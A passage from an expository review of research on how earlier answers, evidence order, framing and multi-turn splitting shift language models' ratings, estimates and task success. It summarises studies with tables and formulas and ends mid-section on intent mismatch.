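A model's earlier ratings can serve as reference points for later ones, which it lacks when it rates each item in isolation. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested this by asking models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, did the task in three ways: rating each amount in a separate prompt, rating the amounts one after another with their previous answers in view, and rating the whole list at once.

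Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, ten times the money produces ten times the feeling. If ρ is close to 0, almost all wins get nearly the same rating. The last column shows the ratio for a typical ρ in each row.

| How the models rated the amounts | ρ | Rating for £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.16 to 0.20 | about 1.5 times |
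| In sequence, earlier ratings visible | 0.34 to 0.56 | about 2.8 times |
| All together | 0.87 to 0.98 | about 9 times |

The same progression appeared when the researchers replaced the amounts with rises and falls in a share price. This is direct evidence that earlier numerical answers change later ones. The ratings spread out over more of the scale, rather than generally moving towards or away from earlier ratings. Having rated a £1 win at 35 gives a model a reason, which it would otherwise lack, to rate a £10 win well above that.

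The averages hide large differences between runs. Each model did the sequential task 30 times, and some runs gave nearly straight lines while others gave nearly flat steps. Runs of the same model were much more alike in the other two conditions. Perhaps the first few ratings set a pattern that the rest followed, but this is hard to confirm because the order of the amounts also varied between runs. The sequential prompts were also longer, and in the money version they included the model's earlier choices between gambles. Marks and Vollberg point out that there is no obvious reason why longer prompts should straighten the curve.

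Ratings that rise more linearly with the amount of money aren't necessarily better, because human feelings about money don't rise linearly. Ratings collected separately and ratings collected in sequence are on different scales, so they can't be pooled.

### Does the order of the questions change a rating?

Many scoring tasks involve several questions about one text, and the earlier answers come before the later questions. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments. The questions started with a comment's general sentiment and ended with whether it called for genocide. The researchers then repeated the task with the questions in reverse order.

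They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates the strictness of a rater from the difficulty of a question. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree",

log-odds of the more hateful answer = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to say yes to the question, α is the rater's threshold and τ is the extra step between the two answers. The values of θ and δ came from human ratings and stayed fixed, so a change in the order of the questions could show up in α.

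Most models rated comments as less hateful in the reversed order, as shown by a higher α. The difference was statistically significant only in the four models that ranked lowest on a general index of capability: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 would reduce a 50% chance to about 35%.

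The shift is in the direction that assimilation would produce. Few comments call for genocide, so the reversed list tends to begin with several mild answers, and the later answers may then stay mild. But α is a single value for all ten questions, so it can't be used to tell which answers changed. Sachdeva and Boudol also asked the questions one at a time and found the thresholds largely the same as before. They collected only one answer per question and comment, so part of the shift for any one comment is sampling noise.

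### Why does a model stop repeating its favourite number?

GPT-4o answers 7 about 70% of the time when asked for a random digit in a new conversation. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) made the same request 30 times in one conversation, which kept the model's previous answers in context. GPT-4o then chose each digit about 10% of the time.

Their measure compares how often an answer a appears in the two settings:

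B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

P_single is the share of 30 separate conversations in which the model gives the answer, and P_multi is the share of 30 turns in one conversation in which it does. For the digit 7, the B-score (P_single − P_multi) is about 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A score near zero means the history made little or no difference to how often the model gives the answer, and a negative score means the model gives it more often when it can see its earlier answers.

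Vo and colleagues asked eight models 36 questions of four types. The next table shows the average probability of GPT-4o's most common answer for each type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Opinion | Which digit do you prefer? | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 0.68 | 0.39 |
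| Easy fact | Which digit is the only even prime number? | close to 1 | close to 1 |

GPT-4o spreads its random choices evenly by avoiding digits it has already used. Vo and colleagues describe this change as the model removing its own bias, which is true of the totals. But every digit depends on the history, whereas a fair random generator's output does not. The drop on hard questions may occur because the model is reconsidering, as Vo and colleagues suggest, or because it treats the repeated question as a sign that its last answer was wrong.

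The type of task seems to determine whether history produces contrast or assimilation. Models move away from their earlier answers when the task calls for variety, as with random digits, and often when the earlier items are different things that set a standard, such as other research proposals. They move towards an earlier verdict when it concerns the same text, as with the typed decision models. None of these studies varied only whether the earlier verdict was on the same text. A direct test would show a judge a prior score of 2 before an essay and say either that the score belongs to this essay or that it belongs to the previous one. If the pattern holds, the essay's score should fall in the first condition and rise in the second.

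## Does the order or framing of the same information change the estimate?

Reordering the same evidence adds no information, so a perfectly rational estimator would reach the same number in any order. Earlier scores and verdicts differ because they add content that a model may have some reason to react to.

Log-odds make this easy to see. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For two independent pieces of evidence, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

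final log-odds = starting log-odds + ln(LR of A) + ln(LR of B)

Suppose the chance of an interest rate cut is 30%, which is a log-odds of −0.85. A weak jobs report is four times as likely if a cut is coming, so it adds ln 4, or 1.39. A rise in inflation is half as likely if a cut is coming, so it adds ln 0.5, or −0.69. The total is −0.15, a probability of 46%. Reading the jobs report first moves the estimate from 30% to 63% and then down to 46%, while reading the inflation figures first moves it to 18% and then up to 46%.

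The order of the evidence doesn't change the final probability, even if the pieces of evidence overlap. When two newspapers report the same leak, whichever report someone reads second adds almost nothing, but the two together add the same amount in either order.

Order can still matter if it carries information. The latest bulletin in a news feed may replace earlier ones, and a speaker may save the strongest argument for last. A fair test of order effects therefore needs evidence whose order carries no information.

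### Can today's estimate predict the next change?

A Bayesian estimate should equal the average of the estimates that could follow the next piece of evidence, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers can also test this property without knowing the right answer. Suppose a weak jobs report has an 80% chance of appearing if a rate cut is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of a cut at 30% should expect a weak report with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. A weak report would raise their estimate to 63%, and any other report would lower it to about 10%. Weighted by the 38% and 62% chances of those reports, the two estimates average 30%.

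Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

E[next estimate | current estimate = p] = p

Someone who expects their estimate to be higher tomorrow, on average, should raise it today.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test how models reason. They fitted a line to many questions,

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

and called the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves 5 points further upwards than one that starts at 30%. The researchers call a positive score "belief entrenchment", because high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

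One study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept a research paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each stage of the models' reasoning from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and question type had a positive score. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero.

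A nonzero slope shows that the starting beliefs and the later changes don't fit together as a Bayesian's would, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. If a model assigns a 60% probability to events that happen 80% of the time, good evidence will usually push its estimate upwards, even if the model applies Bayes' rule correctly to each item. The slope is then positive because the starting beliefs were too cautious. The models' opening sentences may also have sounded more tentative than their conclusions.

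Noise has the opposite effect. If a measured starting belief is too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, which looks like a change of mind. For beliefs that otherwise have the martingale property, the expected score is

−e² / (s² + e²)

where s is the SD of the true starting beliefs across questions and e is the SD of the measurement error. If s is 20 points and e is 6, the score is about −0.08. Noise of this kind would make the true entrenchment larger than the positive scores suggest. However, if GPT-4o misread the start and end of a chain of reasoning in the same way, the error would cancel out of the change.

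A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is rational either. A model that is completely anchored to its first number always repeats it, so there is never a change to predict and the score is exactly zero. Researchers therefore also need to check that the model responds to evidence. He and colleagues did find that scores further from zero went with less accurate forecasts, but they could not show the same relation for decisions about papers.

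### Does it matter which half of a criminal case comes last?

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether the order of evidence changes numerical ratings. They simplified each of six real Polish criminal cases into a statement of the charges, a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The software randomised the order of the two passages and whether the model had to give an intermediate rating after the first. Each model gave 720 final ratings. The human figures for comparison come from an earlier experiment that used the same cases and included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

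| Who rated | Intermediate rating | Final rating, incriminating passage first | Final rating, incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last, which psychologists call a recency effect. Each average covers a slightly different mix of cases, so small differences such as GPT-5.2's 0.23 are imprecise. After adjusting for the case, the researchers still found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2, though much smaller than in GPT-4o. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 hardly changed the average ratings.

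The intermediate rating offers a rough test of self-anchoring. A model that has read only the incriminating passage will presumably give a high intermediate rating, and self-anchoring should then keep its final rating high. Reading the exonerating passage first should have the opposite effect. GPT-4o's final ratings rose by 0.70 when the incriminating passage came first, as self-anchoring predicts, but they rose by 1.27 when it came last, where self-anchoring predicts a fall. GPT-5.2's ratings barely changed when the incriminating passage came first and rose by 0.33 when it came last, again contrary to the prediction. People's ratings fell when the incriminating passage came first and rose when it came last, contrary to the prediction in both orders.

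Bessis and colleagues still say that anchoring on the earlier output could explain the models' behaviour. They suggest replacing the intermediate rating with a question unrelated to guilt, to test whether answering twice alone causes the change. Asking for an intermediate rating also puts the second passage in a later message, and spreading a task over several messages can itself affect a model's answers.

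The recency effect may come from patterns in ordinary writing, where later statements often update or conclude what came before. Giving later statements more weight would then be sensible in most text, but it leads to errors when the order is random. Order itself may not be responsible, because reversing the passages also changes how far each one is from the final question. The experiment did not use filler text to separate the two explanations.

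The researchers also tried three other sets of instructions, and none removed the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points.

### Are newer models less sensitive to order?

Although GPT-5.2 showed a smaller order effect, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors. Earlier research had found that people's preference for early or late evidence can depend on whether they update their beliefs as the evidence arrives or only at the end. Many of the models tested did not follow this pattern.

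Differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Bessis and colleagues compared one older and one newer model from the same company, using six cases with only two blocks of evidence each. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and this pair could be an exception to a trend across many models. The studies' findings about people also differ. In the legal task, humans and models shared a recency effect, and an intermediate rating widened the gap between the two orders for all of them. GPT-5.2 appears less sensitive to order than GPT-4o on these legal cases, but this may not be true of other tasks.

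Another experiment on recent models found only small effects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They put one strong supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order.

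The researchers measured shifts in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. A shift of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which raises a probability of 50% to 56%. The table compares the model's belief when the strong result came first with its average belief for the other three positions. The last column converts this difference into percentage points for a probability that would otherwise be 50%. Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give better probabilities.

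| Model | Extra effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval | Shift from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, returns a probability without writing text | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | +1.2 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | −0.2 |
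| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | −1.6 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | −1.6 |

Reasoning before answering lowered the figure by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. In Ibis0, reasoning also replaced a slight preference for the first position with a slight preference for later ones. The version of Ibis0 with the largest position effect made the most accurate forecasts in the study, so accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency.

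This test is easier than the legal one because the list contains only one informative result and nothing contradicts it. Averaging the three later positions can also hide differences among them. For Ibis0 without reasoning, the result had as much influence in the last position as in the first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no effect of order.

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the models' log-odds add up as Bayes' rule requires. They took a supporting result, constructed an equal and opposite one, and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the sum by 0.26 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55. Qwen3 without reasoning missed it by 7.54, enough to turn 50% into 85%. Some departure may be reasonable, since two contradictory results can cast doubt on the experiments that produced them, but this would hardly justify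 a gap as large as Qwen3's.

Order can affect estimates of quantities too. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value elsewhere. They revealed the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. The language models could end with different results depending on the order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, reaches the same final state every time.

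The models' confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens they wrote, fell at first and then recovered as more points appeared. It reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first. A temporary fall in confidence can be reasonable, because a surprising point can show that the first guess was wrong. But the fall can't justify a different final prediction when the final set of points is identical.

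Lei and Cooper also compared asking for each value in a separate prompt with asking for all of them in one reply. In a single reply, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. The curves produced this way were smoother and more consistent within each reply, but they fitted the original points less well. This resembles self-anchoring, but the earlier numbers are for other points on the curve, so they may also help the model produce a consistent shape.

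### Why might order matter more during a search?

The order of search results can influence a model before it has read the evidence in full, because the first results may determine which documents it opens. Xiao and Yu (2026) studied this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using questions about fictional people and events. They measured which answer a model adopted, not how it estimated numbers.

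The first page of search results contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and a neutral one. The researchers swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents, and let each model make three tool calls to search or open documents. The ten models adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first. The effect was statistically detectable in nine models, but the tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to be sure of even the effect's direction.

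In a comparison condition, the models received all the evidence at once, and order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3-Next, adopted the wrong answer 7.5 points more often when the document supporting that answer came first.

Xiao and Yu warn that these two conditions are not matched. The searching models saw short snippets and had to use tool calls to read further, while the others got the full text of five documents. In the full-text condition, they also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order. The measured order effect was exactly zero for six models, perhaps because they rarely chose the wrong answer with all the evidence in front of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether searching in steps makes a model more sensitive to order or simply leaves it with less information.

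The order effect seems to depend both on which documents a model opens and on how it weighs them. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted that answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right answer, but in 43% of the trials in which it did not. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it opened the right document. The models chose which documents to open, so these comparisons don't prove that opening the right document caused the difference.

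### Does "someone said" weaken the same evidence?

Rewording evidence can change its meaning. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (October 2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked for the probability that a statement about it was true. The prompt then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Each estimate came from a new conversation, so the results concern framing, not conversation history.

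Jhang tested 15 configurations of models and settings. When the new sentence was something the model had "learned", the average estimate moved 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction. The hearsay version reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations and had no established effect in the other two. The table shows how far estimates moved in four of the models.

| Model | Supporting sentence, learned | Supporting sentence, someone said | Opposing sentence, learned | Opposing sentence, someone said |
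|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

It is rational to give somewhat less weight to an unnamed speaker's claim, because the speaker may be wrong. In the earlier example, the jobs report moved an estimate from 30% to 63%. If someone who is right 90% of the time says that the report was weak, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, and the estimate should rise only to 55%. Jhang had no such reliability figure and does not say how large the changes should have been.

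The discount differed between supporting and opposing sentences, which is harder to explain. GPT-6.1 Sol reduced its response by about a tenth for supporting sentences and a third for opposing ones, while OLMo-2 discounted only the supporting sentences. One kind of sentence may have been more believable as hearsay than the other. Jhang treats this breakdown as exploratory.

Hearsay also made more estimates move in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang concludes that the wording shrinks updates and also reverses some of them. Sampling noise could contribute to the increase, because chance can more easily reverse a smaller real movement.

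The answer format also affected the estimates when Jhang asked for five weighted probabilities and averaged them instead of asking for one. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% fell from 29.6% to 4.3%, but the average response to new evidence also fell, from 18.6 to 10.7 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's average response fell much less, from 25.3 to 22.8 points. Estimates from the two formats are therefore not interchangeable, even when the evidence and its wording are the same.

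### Is it the earlier message or what it contains?

An earlier biased remark from a user both turns a single question into a conversation and introduces the bias. To separate these effects, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models from 2024 with no earlier user message, with a neutral one and with one that expressed a bias. They covered nine biases, including anchoring, overoptimistic planning and a preference for the status quo.

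In each condition, the model made a numerical choice about a scenario twice, once with neutral wording and once with wording designed to trigger a bias. The researchers turned the two choices into a score m between −1 and 1, where values near zero mean little bias. They then calculated

presence effect = |m with neutral message| − |m with no message|

content effect = |m with biased message| − |m with neutral message|

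For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 with a neutral one and 0.401 with a biased one. A neutral message therefore raised it by 0.086 (the presence effect), and adding a bias to the message lowered it by 0.035 (the content effect). The presence effect was positive in seven of the eight models and −0.101 in the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The content effect was usually smaller, and it was negative in six models, though in one of these the result could have been due to chance.

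These models were about as susceptible to an anchor in the middle of a conversation as at the start, and an earlier biased remark made little difference to their anchoring.

The presence effect for the other biases is uncertain. The neutral condition added both a user message and the model's reply, so the effect can't be attributed to the user's message alone. The researchers also took the absolute value of each score, so shifts in opposite directions both count as more bias. The average would therefore rise even if a longer conversation only made a model's choices more erratic.

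### Can the order of a scoring guide change the score?

Sachdeva and Boudol's models gave different ratings when the questions came in reverse order. Reversing the order of the scoring instructions can have a similar effect, even when a model gives only one score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score texts from 1 to 5 using a rubric that described each score. They listed the descriptions from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1 or in random order.

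On four collections of texts, reversing the list in the rubric changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores. The average change was 0.21 to 0.29 points, counting unchanged scores as zero. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, reversing the list changed 32% to 46% of scores, and the average change was 0.38 to 0.53 points. These averages count rises and falls alike, so they show that the scores were unstable but not whether the reversed rubric made the judges stricter.

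The order of the rubric probably isn't responsible for all of these changes. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A, without reversing the list, changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, so most of the effect of reversing the list may come from a general sensitivity to small edits. Rounding noise may also have contributed, because the judges wrote detailed feedback before each score, although they ran at temperature zero.

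Noise is also a problem when judges choose between two texts instead of scoring them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the same position both times, and so changed its preferred summary, ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But a judge choosing at random would do this in about half of all pairs. To distinguish a preference for one position from random choice, researchers also need to know how often the judge picks each position and how often it changes its verdict when the order stays the same.

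## Why do models do worse when a task is spread over several turns?

Splitting a task across several messages can do much more damage than reordering the evidence, which usually moves an estimate only moderately. This can happen even when the model has received exactly the same information by the end. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard demonstration. It measured how well models completed tasks, not how far an estimate moved, so its results are only indirect evidence about anchoring.

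### One problem asked in three ways

In one of their problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues gave models each problem in three forms. In the full form, the model gets the original text in one message. For the other two, the researchers cut the text into "shards" containing one piece of information each. The snowball problem has five shards: when the boy will be ready (the question), his upcoming fight with his sister, his speed, his target and the melting rate. In the joined form, a single message lists all the shards. In the sharded form, a second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per message, and the model under test replies each time. The conversation ends when the model gives the right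 answer or the user has nothing left to reveal. The researchers do not tell the model that more details will come.

Suppose the user mentions the melting last, after the model has already divided 60 by 20 and answered "three hours". The model now has to start again. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, giving 4.2 hours in total. That ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours. This mistake would closely resemble the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman described in people.

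The researchers ran each of 600 instructions ten times in each form on 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average score out of 100 across all the models, except in the last row, which covers only 13.

| Task | Full | Joined | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calling software functions | 90 | 89 | 51 |
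| Maths word problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Describing a data table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models scored an average of 39% lower in the sharded form than in the full form, a relative loss equivalent to a fall from 90 to 55. In the joined form, they kept 95.1% of their full-form score, so cutting up and rewording the instructions explains little of the drop. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the researchers split an instruction into two pieces.

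Newer models still show the gap. On the same six tasks, Li and colleagues measured drops ranging from 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.22 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar gap when models answered questions from memory, and the gap remained when they looked up documents.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

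### Are the models less able or less consistent?

A lower average could mean that a model has become incapable of some tasks or that it now succeeds at them only sometimes. Laban and colleagues separated these possibilities using the scores S from repeated runs of one instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

They then averaged both over instructions. Aptitude describes a model's good runs, and unreliability is the distance between its good and bad runs.

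On most of the tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model solves an instruction in all ten runs, aptitude for that instruction is 100 and unreliability is 0. If it solves the instruction in seven runs, aptitude is still 100 but unreliability is also 100. If it never solves it, both are 0. Failures therefore raise unreliability when they are scattered across instructions and lower aptitude when they are concentrated on a few.

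Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded form, and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same sharded instruction were about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded depended on how the conversation happened to go.

Lowering the temperature did not fix this unreliability. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, its unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In sharded conversations, it was still about 30 with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Even at that setting, rounding can change a token in an early reply, and the rest of the conversation then builds on the altered text.

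### How much of the loss comes from the model's own replies?

Laban and colleagues suspected that models answer too early and then rely on what they wrote. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth, and 64.4 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. Even the correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions were spread over several turns than when they were given in full at the start, possibly because they kept code from earlier attempts. But the experiment didn't control when the models first answered, and problems that invite an early guess may be harder for other reasons.

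Scores recovered only partly when the user restated every shard in one last message. GPT-4o-mini averaged 50.4 points in ordinary sharded conversations, 66.5 with the restatement and 84.4 when it received the joined form in a fresh conversation. For GPT-4o, the figures were 59.1, 76.6 and 90.9. The restatement put all the information in one place, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from something else in the earlier conversation.

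Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do worse because of their own past replies (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*). They replaced those replies with short placeholders in 103 maths problems, each split over several turns, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, a model that could see its past replies had carried an invented detail from one turn to the next, or had repeated faulty reasoning until it declared the problem impossible.

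In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) deleted the models' replies completely on 48 of these problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 with its earlier replies included and 43 without them. Mistral-7B went from 3 to 17, and Llama-4 Scout from 41 to 46, though the last difference could be due to chance. Deleting replies also shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the whole effect to the content of the replies.

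Şenol's prompt let a model ask for more information instead of answering. When Mistral-7B could see its earlier requests, it tended to keep asking even after it had received the last piece of information. This was a bigger problem for Mistral-7B than answering too early. A model can evidently persist with an earlier response even when that response contains no number.

*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to questions about videos. The frames stayed in the input throughout, while clues to the question arrived one at a time. For six models, the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies, replaced them with "Noted." or planted a wrong answer in them. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

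| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | "Noted." | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 |

All six models did better when their earlier replies were deleted. The planted wrong answers are more direct evidence that an earlier mistake can cause a later one. They lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 28.9 points but GPT-4.1's by only 2.2. Deleting replies recovered only part of the loss from spreading the clues over several turns, and restating the full question at the end also helped every model.

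### Why did "Acknowledged" help so little on average?

The benefit was much smaller in the widest test, in which Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations covering five models and all six tasks. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Sharding had lowered the models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so the replacement recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. Based on their length-matched control, shorter text does not seem to explain the gain.

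The average effect is small, but some effects were large in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would probably have happened if the model had simply answered again.

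The effect on maths was small, unlike in Şenol's experiment. The studies used different models, but the replacement text may also matter. In the video study, five of the six models did better with no earlier replies than with "Noted.", and Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell sharply with "Noted." A placeholder that looks neutral to a person can still influence the model, perhaps because it suggests that short, empty replies are expected. The gain of 0.027 may therefore be smaller than the gain from deleting the earlier replies.

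Choosing only failed conversations can have the opposite effect. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) focused on problems that GPT-5-mini had most often failed with the full history. Omitting the model's replies raised accuracy by 25 percentage points in maths and 57.9 in coding. This is consistent with the loss that Li and colleagues found in coding, because many of their conversations had gone well, so accuracy could fall when the replies were removed.

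Earlier replies are often useful in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's answers to real users' messages got somewhat worse on average when they removed its earlier replies. But a model judge identified harmful carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, such as settings from one piece of code reappearing in another where they didn't belong. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, the carry-over disappeared in every case they retested. Length is therefore an unlikely cause, although the judge had little chance of finding carry-over from replies that had been removed.

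### Which replies do the damage?

Li and colleagues developed a procedure called Turn Surgery to find out which earlier replies matter. They started with 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. For each one, they

1. chose one of the model's earlier replies and left everything before it unchanged;
2. replaced that reply with "Acknowledged";
3. sent the user's remaining messages exactly as before, with the model writing a new reply to each;
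4. scored the final reply and compared it with the original result.

They repeated this for every earlier reply in the conversation, which gave 1,440 usable results. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the score. Weighting each conversation equally, 31.5% of replacements improved the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. The average gain was 0.148. More than one replacement helped in 100 of the 151 conversations, so the poor score often could not be traced to a single reply. How close a reply was to the end hardly predicted whether replacing it would help.

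The 63.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If a failed conversation had a 15% chance of succeeding whenever the model rewrote its later replies, the chance of at least one success in six independent attempts would be

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

even if replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" did nothing. The researchers therefore needed an unedited replay, in which they kept the original reply and had the model rewrite only what followed.

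This control covered 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. In 219 comparisons, the edited version scored higher than the unedited replay 57 times, lower 35 times and the same 127 times. Its average advantage was 0.085 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). The edits therefore had a real effect on this model, but the other four models had no equivalent control.

### Does the model misunderstand what the user wants?

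Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that guessing the missing details is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful. The trouble starts when the user supplies another detail without objecting to the guess, and the model takes this as approval. They express a model's performance as

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

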